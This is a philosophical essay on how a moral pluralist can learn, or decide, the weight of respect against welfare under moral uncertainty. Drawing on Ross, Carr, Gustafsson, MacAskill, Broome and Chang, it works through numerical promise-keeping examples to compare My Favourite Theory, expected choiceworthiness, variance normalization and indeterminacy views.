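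Someone could accept all of this without changing her mind about any promise. In *The Foundations of Ethics* (1939), Ross significantly altered his theory and argued that his earlier view had been mistaken. Olsen thinks that Ross's objections to his earlier theory fail and that it is better than the later one. Olsen's position would make no sense if learning what Ross thought were the same as learning what is right.

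The same is true of weights. If scholars found a notebook in which Ross had set the strength of a promise at 100, they would know what he had in mind when he wrote that only a "much greater disparity" in good could justify breaking one. But they would learn how much promises actually count only to the extent that they trusted his judgement, as they might trust any other thoughtful person's.

### Ross on learning how much duties count

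Ross thought that we learn the general duties much as we learn arithmetic. We find that two matches and two more make four, then that two balls and two more make four, and by reflecting on such cases we see that two and two must make four. Similarly, we see that keeping one particular promise is prima facie right, and then that keeping another is. When we are mature enough to think in general terms, we see that keeping any promise is prima facie right.

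Ross did not think we could become certain in this way of how the duties balance. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he held that a statement is certain only if it is self-evident or follows validly from self-evident premises, and that judgements about our actual duty meet neither condition. If two sides of a triangle are equal, two of its angles are equal, whatever else is true of the triangle. Similarly, keeping a promise is prima facie right whatever else is true of the act. But whether the act is right on the whole depends on how all its morally relevant features balance. Ross thought nothing in mathematics is like this, since no figure has one property that tends to make its angles equal and another that tends to make them unequal.

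Still, Ross thought there is a truth about our actual duty for us to discover. He considered the suggestion that the right act is the one I have most reason to think right on my evidence. Suppose I think act A is my duty, then acquire perfect knowledge and see that my duty is B. Ross said I would conclude that B was the right act for me, even if nobody should blame me for doing A. So an opinion about how the duties balance in a particular case can be mistaken.

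Ross thought our only guide to the balance is a sense of our duty in the particular circumstances, which we form after as much reflection as we can manage and which is "highly fallible". He quoted Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception. But we can learn a lot from fallible perceptions if we can check them against one another. Ross took the convictions of thoughtful people as the data of ethics. He thought these convictions came from many generations of reflection, which had made people very sensitive to moral distinctions. Alan therefore has more evidence than his own hunches.

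It is less clear that Alan could learn a weight in this way. Ross may have seen no general rules for comparing the duties because their strength varies from case to case with no pattern. If so, a judgement about one promise is no guide to the next, and there is no stable w for Alan to discover.

However, Ross made some general comparisons himself. To support his view that not harming people comes before helping them, he pointed out that we would not normally think it justifiable to kill one person to keep another alive, or to steal from one person to give alms to another. He drew a general conclusion about relative stringency from judgements about types of case. Ross never claimed that we learn about stringency this way, but it resembles his account of how we learn the general duties. The main difference is that a comparison drawn from fallible judgements can only be a probable opinion.

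On Ross's view, we can seemingly learn the relative stringency of duties, at least roughly. We can discover that one duty is usually weightier than another, and perhaps that it is much weightier. Ross gives us little reason to expect a precise figure. He assumed that an outcome has a definite amount of goodness, even though we can't measure it exactly, but he made no such claim about the strength of a duty.

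### Carr's actual moral utility function

Ross had no numerical account of how confident we should be in a probable opinion about duty, or of what to do when we have several. Jennifer Carr offered one in *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020) while working on a different problem. Maximising expected choiceworthiness requires comparing values across rival theories, and many philosophers doubt that we can do this. Carr proposed to avoid these comparisons by leaving the theories out of her account.

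Carr suggested instead that a person can have credences about "the actual moral utility function". A utility function gives each option a number that represents how valuable it is. Carr defines the actual moral utility function as "the utility function determined by whichever moral theory is in fact correct" (quoted in Aboodi 2022, *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*). We can have opinions about this function without knowing which theory is correct, just as I can be 60 per cent confident that the winner of the next election will be over fifty without having any idea who will win.

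Write U for the actual moral utility function, whatever it turns out to be. Carr's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value according to U. For an option a that might have any of the values v₁ to vₙ, this is

EU(a) = v₁ × Cr(U(a) = v₁) + v₂ × Cr(U(a) = v₂) + … + vₙ × Cr(U(a) = vₙ).

This looks much like the formula for expected choiceworthiness, but the credences are about the option's value rather than about which theory is true.

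Carr compares this kind of uncertainty with wondering how much another person likes coffee. Suppose I am deciding whether to bring a colleague coffee or tea, and I don't know whether she likes coffee a little or loves it. I have one person in mind and am unsure about her tastes, so I don't have to imagine two different colleagues and work out how to compare their pleasure. Similarly, someone who is unsure about U has one function in mind and does not know what values it gives. Aboodi replies that this method still leaves people with value comparisons to justify, but argues that they can use it anyway.

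### How Alan could learn the weight

Carr does not discuss Alan, but her proposal fits his case well. He is certain that respect and welfare are the only basic considerations, and we can suppose he is also certain that they combine in a weighted sum. He is then certain that U gives every option the value wr + (1 − w)u, where r is the option's score on respect and u is its score on welfare. The only thing he doesn't know about U is the weight w.

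Suppose he starts with the same credences as Dina, 0.5 in w = 0.2 and 0.5 in w = 0.6. Like her, he prefers to break the promise, by 4.8 to 4.

He now thinks about a different case. A doctor can tell a patient an upsetting truth, which scores 10 on respect and 0 on welfare, or a comforting lie, which scores 0 on respect and 10 on welfare. Telling the truth is better if w is above 0.5. It is therefore better if w = 0.6 and worse if w = 0.2. Alan asks a friend whose judgement is right in two-thirds of cases like this one, whatever the true weight is, and she thinks that the doctor should tell the truth. The probability that she would think so is 2/3 if w = 0.6 and 1/3 if w = 0.2. By Bayes' theorem, Alan's new credence in w = 0.6 is

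(2/3 × 0.5) / (2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.5) = 2/3.

His mean weight on respect rises from 0.4 to about 0.467 (2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.2). This is above the 0.444 threshold at which keeping the promise becomes the better choice.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in pluralism | 1 | 1 |
| Credence in w = 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| Mean weight on respect | 0.4 | 0.467 |
| Expected value of keeping the promise | 4 | 4.67 |
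| Expected value of breaking the promise | 4.8 | 4.27 |

Alan will now keep his promise. An argument about how much respect matters has changed his mind about what to do, but he is exactly as sure of pluralism as he was before. His friend's opinion moves his credence from one of the two weights he considers to the other, and pluralism is true on both. Since he began with credence 1 in pluralism, conditionalization keeps it at 1.

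He could have changed his mind on weaker evidence. He would prefer keeping the promise if his credence in w = 0.6 were more than about 0.611, so evidence just over 1.57 times as likely under that weight as under the other would be enough. If he consulted a second, equally reliable friend who independently agreed with the first, his credence in w = 0.6 would rise to 0.8 and his mean weight to 0.52.

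Alan is certain that the true weight is either 0.2 or 0.6, so he does not believe that it is 0.467. That figure in the table is a mean, which only summarises how the two possibilities bear on his choice.

The friend's reliability is the weakest part of the example. Alan has no list of correct moral answers to check her judgements against, as he could check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather. He can check whether she is consistent, whether she knows the facts and whether other thoughtful people agree with her, which is roughly what Ross recommended. If he is unsure how reliable she is, he should average the reliabilities he thinks possible, weighted by his credence in each. An average of 0.5 would make her opinion useless to him here. The example therefore shows that Alan can learn the weight if moral judgements are better than chance, but it gives no reason to think they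 are.

### Whether an unfinished theory can be learned

A critic could accept all of this and still deny that Alan has learned anything about the contents of his theory. The theory he accepted is that respect and welfare are the only basic considerations and that both have some weight. It did not include a figure for w before he asked his friend, and it still does not. Similarly, Conan Doyle never tells us Sherlock Holmes's blood type, and no research would reveal it, because there is nothing more to the character than what is in the stories and what follows from them. On this view, if Alan adds w = 0.6, he has a new, more specific theory. He has learned something about morality, but nothing about the contents of his original theory.

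The history of physics gives this objection some support. In Newton's theory, the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. But Newton had no measured value for the constant needed to calculate the force from this proportion. In 1798, Henry Cavendish measured the tiny attraction between lead balls, and his results let later physicists calculate the constant accurately. Someone who was certain of Newton's law throughout could still have learned a great deal from Cavendish. We would naturally say that she had learned how strong gravity is, not what Newton's theory said.

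The follower of Newton was already certain of the law, but she still had something to learn, and she could accept the new figure without switching to a rival theory. If Alan's case is similar, he can learn how much respect matters while remaining certain of pluralism, even if the objection is right that "what the theory says" is a poor name for what he has learned.

Alan could also reply that the critic has misunderstood which theory he believes. By "my theory" he may mean the true way of weighing respect and welfare, whatever it is, and use the few sentences he could write down only to indicate what he is talking about. People talked about water for thousands of years before chemists discovered that it was H₂O, and Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that the word had referred to the same stuff all along. If the name of Alan's theory works like this, the theory has always included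 the correct weight, and his friend has given him evidence about what that weight is.

On this reply, "pluralism" refers to the true way of weighing the two considerations. If the true weight is 0.6, then Beth, who puts it at 0.4, is mistaken about the content of her own theory, which is odd. The critic would say that she fully understands her theory but that it is false. Both descriptions seem acceptable, and on either one we would expect Beth to give up 0.4 if she learned the true weight.

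A more serious limitation is that the reply works only if there is a true way of weighing respect and welfare for the name to refer to. Some pluralists think there is one but that it isn't exact. If Carl is right that only one of the two considerations matters, the actual moral utility function gives the other no weight, and nobody can learn from it how a pluralist should balance the two. Carr's definition likewise assumes that some moral theory is correct. Brian Tomasik would reject that assumption, since he thinks the importance of brain size is up to us.

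People who merely doubt pluralism have another option. Someone with credence 0.3 in pluralism can calculate how likely it is that w = 0.6 on the supposition that pluralism is true, by dividing her credence that both claims are true by 0.3. She can revise this figure as she learns more, and she doesn't need to assume that the name "pluralism" refers to anything. But Carl can't do this calculation, because his credence in pluralism is 0.

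Whichever way Alan describes his theory, he should have the same credences about w and should keep his promise. The description changes how many theories he was considering. If he has one theory with an unknown weight, he was certain which theory was true but unsure what it contained. If each weight makes a separate theory, he was divided between two theories from the start, and he was doing much the same thing as Carl when his friend's opinion moved his credence from w = 0.2 to w = 0.6.

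## The view that uncertain contents are several versions of a theory, each with its own probability

Aird suggested the second description in his note. He thought the closest Alan could come to updating would be to change his beliefs about what the combined theory says, for example by deciding that it leans further towards Kant than he had supposed. But if Alan can do that, Aird added, he might be better described as unsure between several versions of the theory.

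Aird did not develop the proposal, but there is a simple argument for it. The version with w = 0.2 implies that Alan should break his promise, and the version with w = 0.6 implies that he should keep it, so they cannot both be true. Utilitarianism and Kant's ethics are rivals for the same reason, and this is enough for Alan to have a credence in each version. The two versions may be much more alike than utilitarianism and Kant's ethics are, but they are still separate hypotheses, just as a detective who suspects one of two identical twins has two hypotheses.

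The argument works however close together the weights are. If breaking the promise scores 8 on welfare, keeping it is better whether w is 0.45 or 0.46. If breaking it scored 8.35, keeping it would be better only when w was above about 0.455, so it would be better at 0.46 but not at 0.45. Any two different weights give different verdicts in some possible choice of this kind, so a theory with one unknown weight has infinitely many versions.

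### My Favourite Theory

For some rules about how to act under moral uncertainty, it matters a great deal whether we say that Alan has two theories or one theory in two versions.

The simplest of these rules is to follow the theory in which one has most credence. Edward Gracely proposed it in 1996, and it later got the slightly mocking name My Favourite Theory. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, points out that many people seem to live by it, since they call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to do what that theory requires. Another attraction is that the rule doesn't require comparing amounts of value across theories.

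MacAskill and colleagues object that the rule's verdicts depend on how we count theories. In their example, Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She has credence 0.4 in a non-consequentialist theory that forbids the killing and 0.6 in hedonistic utilitarianism, which permits it, so under the rule she should kill. Then she notices that hedonistic utilitarianism is really two slightly different theories, and she gives each a credence of 0.3. Both permit the killing, but the theory she has most credence in is now the non-consequentialist one. Under the rule she should therefore not kill, although she has learned nothing that bears on killing.

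Pluralism is especially prone to this problem because its supporters can always disagree about the weights. Suppose Ella has credence 0.4 in utilitarianism, on which only welfare matters, and 0.6 in pluralism. She thinks if pluralism is true, the weight on respect is equally likely to be 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. She faces the usual choice between keeping a promise and helping some strangers.

| Theory or version | Credence | Keeping the promise | Breaking it |
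|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.4 | 0 | 8 |
| Pluralism, w = 0.7 | 0.2 | 7 | 2.4 |
| Pluralism, w = 0.8 | 0.2 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Pluralism, w = 0.9 | 0.2 | 9 | 0.8 |

If pluralism counts as one theory, it is Ella's favourite and she should keep the promise. If each version of pluralism counts as a separate theory, utilitarianism is her favourite and she should break the promise. But all three versions favour keeping it, and she is 60 per cent confident that keeping it is right however we count the theories.

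Dividing pluralism into more versions makes the problem worse. If Ella spread her credence in pluralism evenly over every weight between 0.7 and 0.9, each exact weight would have credence 0. Under My Favourite Theory, she should then follow utilitarianism even if she had only 0.01 credence in it and 0.99 in pluralism.

### How to count theories

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended My Favourite Theory in 2014 and proposed that two theories count as versions of the same theory for you if and only if you are certain that you will never face a choice on which they disagree. This rule helps Sophie as long as her two forms of utilitarianism differ only in cases she is sure she will never face.

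It doesn't help Ella much. If breaking a promise would do 30 units of good instead of 8, the version with w = 0.7 favours breaking it, by 9 to 7, and the version with w = 0.8 favours keeping it, by 8 to 6. If Ella thinks she might someday face choices that divide her three versions like this, they count as three theories and she must break today's promise. If she is certain that she never will, they count as one theory and she must keep it. It is hard to believe that her duty today depends on whether she might face a quite different choice in ten years.

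MacAskill and colleagues give a more extreme example. Tracy must choose between a larger total benefit that is unequally distributed and a slightly smaller one that is equally distributed. She has credence 0.02 in utilitarianism, which favours the larger total, and 0.98 in prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. But she doesn't know exactly how much more weight, so she has credence 0.01 in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism. These versions all favour the equal distribution here and disagree only in a few rare cases. Since she might face one of those cases, Gustafsson and Torpman's rule treats the versions as 98 separate theories, each less probable than utilitarianism, and requires her to follow utilitarianism.

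Gustafsson replies that this objection must rest on one of two ideas. The first is that Tracy should do whatever is most likely to be right. That is a different rule, My Favourite Option, which he and Torpman had rejected because it can lead someone through a series of choices that leaves her worse off than when she started. The second is that the 98 versions belong together. If they do, there is a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and supporters of My Favourite Theory can adopt it.

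The second half of this reply is somewhat persuasive. Ella's three versions recognise the same two considerations, which looks like a good reason to group them. But once they are grouped, "follow pluralism" gives her no guidance when the versions disagree. To get round this, Christian Tarsney proposed in 2017 that people average over theories whose values they can compare and then follow the group with the highest total credence. MacAskill and colleagues answer that this doesn't help Tracy if her versions of prioritarianism can't be compared, because each version is then a group by itself.

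Gustafsson also suggests that a bias against theories with arbitrary elements might be justified, since arbitrariness counts against a theory. I doubt this helps in Ella's case. She may have already lowered her probability for pluralism because it needs a weight that nobody can explain, and still have given it 0.6. If she then has to divide that 0.6 among pluralism's versions before comparing it with utilitarianism, she penalises pluralism twice.

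Gustafsson has since given up My Favourite Theory for a reason unrelated to counting. Suppose you have credence 0.5 in each of two theories and expect to hear an argument that will raise your credence in one of them to 0.6. If the argument supports the first theory, you will choose between a risky option, worth 5 on the first theory and 1 on the second, and a safe option worth 4 on both. If it supports the second theory, you will face the same choice with the risky option's values swapped. My Favourite Theory tells you to take the risky option in both cases.

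Suppose the first theory is true. The argument then has a 0.6 chance of supporting it, so the expected value of always taking the risky option is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always taking the safe option would give you 4. The calculation is the same if the second theory is true, so you can see in advance that the rule gives you a worse plan whichever theory is correct.

We can read the two theories in this example as two versions of pluralism. Dina would then do badly by following the weight she found most likely, even if everyone agreed on how to count the versions.

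### Expected choiceworthiness and grouping

If Ella maximises expected choiceworthiness instead, it doesn't matter how she groups her versions. Write U for utilitarianism, P for pluralism and V₁, V₂ and V₃ for its three versions. Her credence in a version is her credence in pluralism multiplied by her credence in the version given pluralism:

Cr(Vᵢ) = Cr(P) × Cr(Vᵢ given P).

For w = 0.7, this is 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2. If she treats each version as a separate theory, the expected choiceworthiness of an option a is

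EC(a) = Cr(U) × CWᵤ(a) + Cr(V₁) × CW₁(a) + Cr(V₂) × CW₂(a) + Cr(V₃) × CW₃(a).

Substituting the first equation into the second and taking out the common factor Cr(P) gives

EC(a) = Cr(U) × CWᵤ(a) + Cr(P) × [Cr(V₁ given P) × CW₁(a) + Cr(V₂ given P) × CW₂(a) + Cr(V₃ given P) × CW₃(a)].

The part in square brackets is the average value of a within pluralism. So the second equation treats her as having four theories, the third treats her as having two, and both give the same total.

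In the promise case, treating the versions separately gives keeping the promise an expected value of 0.2 × 7 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 = 4.8, and breaking it 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 2.4 + 0.2 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 4.16. If she averages within pluralism first, keeping the promise is worth 8 on pluralism and breaking it is worth 1.6. The totals are the same, 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 and 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 1.6 = 4.16, so she should keep the promise on either method.

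MacAskill and colleagues face a similar problem about counting options, because some of their own rules give different results if we divide one option into two. They solve it by giving each option a size, so that the two halves together count for as much as the original. They say they can't see how to do the same for theories to rescue My Favourite Theory. But credence already behaves like a size, since splitting a theory splits the credence in it. My Favourite Theory has trouble with splitting because it selects the single theory with the most credence, whereas expected choiceworthiness adds up the contributions of all the theories.

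This result assumes that rival theories share a common unit, which many philosophers doubt. Côté (2023) goes further in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, arguing that on very minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is, expected choiceworthiness is undefined and any rule for decisions under moral uncertainty will have pathological results. If he is right that expected choiceworthiness is undefined, Ella has no total to calculate, whether or not she groups her versions. The equations show only that regrouping can't change the total if it exists.

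### Rules that rescale each theory

MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance normalization for theories that measure how much better one option is than another but have no common unit. The variance of a theory's values is the average squared distance of those values from their mean. The rule rescales each theory's values so that all the theories have the same variance, which is meant to give theories with equal credence equal influence on the decision. The agent then maximizes expected choiceworthiness using the rescaled values.

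In the promise case, utilitarianism assigns 0 to keeping the promise and 8 to breaking it. The mean is 4 and each value is 4 away from it, so the variance is 16. Subtracting the mean from each value and dividing by 4, the square root of the variance, gives −1 for keeping the promise and +1 for breaking it. When there are only two options, every theory that ranks one above the other ends up with values of −1 and +1, however far apart its original values were.

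Grouping now matters if the versions disagree. Suppose Ella's credences change to 0.45 in utilitarianism, 0.2 in pluralism with w = 0.4 and 0.35 in pluralism with w = 0.6. Pluralism with w = 0.4 favours breaking the promise, by 4.8 to 4, and pluralism with w = 0.6 favours keeping it, by 6 to 3.2. Weighted by her credences in the two versions, the average value within pluralism is about 5.27 for keeping the promise and 3.78 for breaking it.

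If Ella averages first and then rescales, pluralism counts as one theory with credence 0.55 that favours keeping the promise. Keeping it gets 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 and breaking it gets −0.1. If she rescales each version separately, the version with w = 0.4 favours breaking the promise, as utilitarianism does. Keeping it then gets 0.35 − 0.45 − 0.2 = −0.3, and breaking it gets 0.3. The first method is like an American presidential election, where most states give all their electoral votes to the statewide winner, while the second is like a national popular vote.

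A third possibility is to rescale the versions together. MacAskill and colleagues say we should rescale theories as a set if they are comparable with one another but not with the rest, because we would otherwise lose what we know about how they compare. The version with w = 0.4 prefers breaking the promise by only 0.8, and the version with w = 0.6 prefers keeping it by 2.8, but separate rescaling turns both preferences into 2. Ella can instead divide both versions by the square root of the variance of all four values (4, 4.8, 6 and 3.2), counted equally. This is about 1.03, so the preferences become about 0.77 and 2.71.

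| How Ella treats pluralism | Choice | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Averages the versions, then rescales | Keep | 0.20 |
| Rescales each version separately | Break | 0.60 |
| Rescales the versions as a set | Break | 0.11 |

The first method has another strange consequence. Suppose Ella learns that w is not 0.4. By conditionalization, her credence in utilitarianism rises to 0.5625 and her credence in w = 0.6 rises to 0.4375. With only one version of pluralism left, she should now break the promise, even though the version she ruled out favoured breaking it. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a case from Tarsney with the same structure, except that the parts of the theory are states of the world instead of versions. They consider the result a problem and tentatively respond by taking the expectation over theories and facts together, without averaging within a theory first.

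If we treat versions the same way, we should reject the first method. To choose between the other two, Ella needs to know whether the versions are comparable with each other, and we can't settle that by calling them one theory or two.

A similar issue arises when people divide resources between moral theories. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) discuss the idea that donors should split their money between charities in proportion to their credence in the theories that recommend each one. They say philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, and they develop a bargaining-based rule that is consistent with the idea.

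Suppose utilitarianism and the version of pluralism with w = 0.4 recommend a malaria charity, while the version with w = 0.6 recommends compensating people whom the donor has wronged. Ella's credences in these are 0.45, 0.2 and 0.35 respectively. If the versions count separately, a simple split in proportion to her credences gives the malaria charity 65 per cent. If pluralism counts as one theory and the average of its versions favours compensation, the charity gets 45 per cent. Counting the versions separately seems better here, since Ella is 65 per cent confident that the malaria charity is the right choice.

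### Two levels of credence

Someone could accept all this and still object that a list of versions misdescribes Alan. Before he asked his friend, he had credence 0.5 in each of two versions. A person evenly divided between utilitarianism and Kant's ethics also has credence 0.5 in each of two theories. Alan is certain that promises and welfare both matter, but the other person isn't certain that either matters in itself, and the credences alone don't show this difference.

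We can avoid this by using two levels. The first contains a person's credences in theories, and the second her credences in the versions of each theory, assuming that theory is true.

| Agent | Credence in theories | Credence in versions, given the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Alan | Pluralism 1 | w = 0.2: 0.5; w = 0.6: 0.5 |
| Carl | Respect-only 0.4; welfare-only 0.6 | One version of each |
| Ella, at first | Utilitarianism 0.4; pluralism 0.6 | One version of utilitarianism; w = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9: 1/3 each |

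Statisticians often arrange hypotheses this way. Someone examining a coin might have credence 0.7 that it is fair and 0.3 that it is biased, and also have credences about how often it would land heads if it were biased. A gambler who is certain that the coin is biased but doesn't know by how much still has something to learn, and Alan is in the same position.

The two-level model contains no more information than a flat list that describes each version. We can multiply the credences at the two levels to get the list, or add up the credences in the versions to recover the credence in pluralism. The objection therefore applies to a list of bare numbers, but not to one that includes the weights.

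Being certain of pluralism may be no more than being certain that one of its versions is true. Suppose Fay has credence 0.5 in each of Alan's two weights, but only because two teachers she trusts defended them. If she found out that both teachers were frauds, she would become a utilitarian, while Alan would look for another weight. Their credences seem to match, although their commitment to pluralism differs. But it would be more accurate to give each of them a little credence in something else, Alan in other weights and Fay in utilitarianism. So Fay was never quite certain of pluralism, and a longer list of her credences would show this.

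A harder question for the two-level model is where one theory ends and another begins. Pluralism requires both considerations to have some weight, so a theory with w = 0.0001 is pluralist and one with w = 0 is not. But someone who puts w at 0.0001 would break the promise for a welfare gain of just over 0.001. She would nearly always agree with a utilitarian and often disagree with a pluralist who puts w at 0.9. Gustafsson and Torpman's rule might therefore group her with the utilitarian. If we group theories by what matters according to each, she belongs with the other pluralist, since both think a broken promise is a loss in itself. Each grouping is useful for some purpose, and Ella can choose either without changing her expected choiceworthiness.

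Aboodi reaches a similar conclusion about the label "theory" in his reply to Carr. He imagines a diner called Inti whose intuitions conflict about whether to eat fish. She constructs two hypotheses about the value of eating it, using the same unit for both, and averages over them. Aboodi argues that her comparisons would be just as justified if she thought of each hypothesis as a theory, or as a family of theories with common features, because she built both with the same unit.

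The arithmetic is therefore the same for uncertainty about which theory is true and uncertainty about what a theory says, since both are credences spread over rival possibilities. The two differ in how much the possibilities have in common. Every version that Alan takes seriously implies that breaking a promise leaves him something to make up for, so he can be certain of that, whereas Carl can't. This difference is a matter of degree. A utilitarian who doesn't know whether welfare consists in pleasure or in getting what one wants is still certain that welfare matters, and even Carl is certain that only one of his two considerations matters. The two kinds of uncertainty might also differ in how evidence affects them, or in whether there is a common unit, but those differences wouldn't follow just from calling the possibilities versions of one theory.

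The proposal assumes that one of the versions is true. A pluralist who thinks that promises matter a good deal, but can't have an exact numerical weight, would have to reject every version.

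## The view that the contents are partly indeterminate

Gita is a pluralist of this kind. She is as sure as Dina that respect and welfare are the only basic considerations, but she thinks no exact weight on respect is correct. A weight of 0.1 would give promises too little importance, and 0.7 would give them too much. In her view, any weight from 0.2 to 0.6 is a permissible way of making the theory precise.

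Gita can write down the same versions of pluralism as Dina, but she doesn't treat them as competing hypotheses, one of which is true. In *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Jennifer Carr uses the latitude of Chile to explain the difference. The most accurate answer is a range, from 17 to 56 degrees south, and someone who gives it isn't unsure where Chile is. If Gita is right, Dina's credence of 0.5 in w = 0.6 is like a credence of 0.5 that Chile's latitude is exactly 30 degrees. There is no fact that could settle whether w = 0.6, so if Dina bet on it, no one could determine whether she had won.

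### The test by small improvements

The usual argument for indeterminacy starts from choices where neither option seems better and yet they don't seem equally good. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), call such options incommensurable and trace a test for them to Joseph Raz (1986). Two options pass the test if neither is better than the other and there could be a third option that is better than only one of them. Suppose you can't rank a week in Iceland against a week in Seoul. If they were equally good, a slightly better meal on the flight to Reykjavik would make Iceland the better holiday, but most people think it wouldn't.

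Gita's choice about the promise passes this test. Suppose breaking it would now do 8.5 units of good for the strangers instead of 8.

| | w = 0.2 | w = 0.6 | Dina's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the promise | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Breaking it to do 8 units of good | 6.4 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Breaking it to do 8.5 units of good | 6.8 | 3.4 | 5.1 |

The extra half unit raises the value of breaking the promise on every permissible weight. But keeping the promise is still better at w = 0.6 and worse at w = 0.2, so neither option is better on every permissible weight, just as before.

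Much larger changes would make no difference either. Breaking the promise is better on every permissible weight only if it does more than 15 units of good, and keeping it is better on every permissible weight only if breaking it would do less than 2.5. Between those figures, Gita thinks that neither option is determinately better. Dina, with credence 0.5 in each of the two endpoints, switches from keeping the promise to breaking it at a single point, about 6.67 units. She therefore prefers to break it at 8, and at 6.67 the smallest improvement to either option would decide the matter for her.

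### Vagueness and parity

John Broome thinks incommensurability is vagueness. In *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (1997), he asked whether Salisbury Cathedral or Stonehenge is more impressive, and said there is no determinate answer. In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book, he compares a reddish orange with a range of colours that runs from pure red to bluish purple. Colours at the red end are definitely redder than the orange and colours at the purple end definitely aren't, but some in the middle are borderline. He thinks "better" is vague in the same way.

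Broome assumes supervaluationism, a theory on which a vague word has many permissible sharpenings. Each sharpening draws a precise boundary, and a claim is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. Gita's weights would be sharpenings of "better". On each sharpening, exactly one weight is correct, so it is definitely true that some weight is correct, although no particular weight definitely is. If Broome is right, Gita should say that each permissible version of pluralism is neither definitely true nor definitely false, rather than reject every version.

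Broome once argued that vagueness leaves no room for any other kind of incommensurability. His argument relied on the collapsing principle: if X is definitely not better than Y, but it isn't definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. Luke Elson found a counterexample. He prefers large countries for his holidays, but he doesn't care how large. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is borderline. So Ireland is definitely not better than France, and it isn't definite that France is not better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better. But France would be definitely better only if it were definitely large, and it is only borderline.

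Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions. In *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009), Wlodek Rabinowicz had already cast doubt on Broome's claim that vagueness rules out incommensurability. Elson still thinks that incommensurability is vagueness, and he defends that view without the principle in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* (2017).

Ruth Chang, in another chapter of the same book, argues that vagueness is the wrong explanation. If it is vague whether a man is bald, we can simply decide to call him bald, and there is nothing more to settle. But someone who can't choose between investment banking and interior design won't settle which is the better career by declaring that it is banking. Chang thinks there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being on a par. Options on a par are comparable and roughly similar in value, but very different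 in kind.

Chang supports this with the chaining argument. Suppose neither a novelist nor a poet is better than the other, and imagine a series of novelists, each slightly worse than the one before, ending with one who is plainly worse than the poet and therefore comparable with the poet. Chang thinks that a small change in one respect can't turn comparable things into incomparable ones, so the original novelist must also be comparable with the poet. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with", since removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap either, but removing enough grains does.

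Broome's and Chang's views both imply that a pluralist could know everything relevant to a choice and still find no determinate weight to apply, though neither philosopher asks whether she can learn the weights of her theory.

### Choosing without an exact weight

Gita still has to decide what to do about her promise. Isaac Levi's *Hard Choices* (1986) is about making decisions while a conflict between one's values is unresolved. As Carr presents it, Levi requires a rational choice to be best on at least one permissible way of valuing the options. Amartya Sen defended a weaker condition, on which a choice is acceptable as long as no single alternative is better on every permissible way of valuing the options.

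Both conditions allow Gita to take either of her two options, but they can differ when there is a third. Suppose that she could also turn up late and help some of the strangers on the way, which scores 4 on both respect and welfare. This compromise is worth 4 whatever the weight is. Levi's condition rules it out, because on every weight one of the other two options is worth at least 4.44. Sen's condition allows it, because neither of the other options is better than the compromise on every weight. Keeping the promise is worth only 2 at w = 0.2, and breaking it is worth only 3.2 at w = 0.6.

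Carr also describes a more cautious rule, which compares the options by their lowest values. These are 2 for keeping the promise, 3.2 for breaking it and 4 for the compromise, so the rule picks the compromise, the one option that Levi's condition forbids. If Gita thinks the conflict is permanent, this seems to count somewhat against Levi's condition, because there is no true weight for her to find that would show the compromise to be second best.

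Whether the conflict is permanent depends on whether the incompleteness is tentative or assertive, a distinction of Sen's that Gray summarises in the lecture slides *Optimization and Maximization*. Incompleteness is tentative when someone has not yet definitively compared two options, and assertive when she explicitly denies that they are comparable. More thought may remove tentative incompleteness, but if she is right that the options are not comparable, there is no comparison left to make. Sen (1997) pointed out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging, so either kind can be present when someone acts.

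Gita's incompleteness is assertive. A pluralist who had just begun to think about promises might have tentative incompleteness, and might make the same choice as Gita today, but she would have a reason to keep thinking. Dina has neither kind of incompleteness, since she can rank every pair of options by expected value.

### Discovery and decision

If Gita's view is correct, she can still learn something about promises. She might realise that any weight below 0.45 fails to take them seriously. Keeping the promise would then be better on every remaining weight. She would have discovered something about which weights are permissible.

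If Gita instead moved to a weight within the permissible range, such as w = 0.6, without finding anything wrong with the lower weights, she would have made a decision. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, someone can create a new reason for one of them by committing herself to it or to some feature of it. If Gita commits herself to being a person who keeps her word, she may then have most reason to keep this promise, but she won't have found out that promises mattered that much all along. Chang contrasts committing with drifting, in which someone chooses an option only for reasons it already had.

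Broome and Chang disagree about how far a person may change direction without a commitment. Broome's example is one of Jean-Paul Sartre's students in occupied France, who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French. Suppose the student turns down a fairly safe route to Britain, then leaves the next day by a more dangerous one. Each choice seems permissible on its own, but together they leave him worse off than if he had taken the safer route.

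Gita could do the same. In the morning she can do 8.5 units of good by breaking her promise, but she keeps it. In the afternoon she can do 8 units by breaking it, and this time she does. Her morning choice was wrong on any weight below about 0.459, and her afternoon choice was wrong on any weight above about 0.444. Every permissible weight makes at least one of these choices wrong, so Broome would conclude that she definitely did something wrong, even if it isn't definite which choice it was. He doesn't think it follows that she should have kept the promise in the afternoon, when she could no longer change her morning choice.

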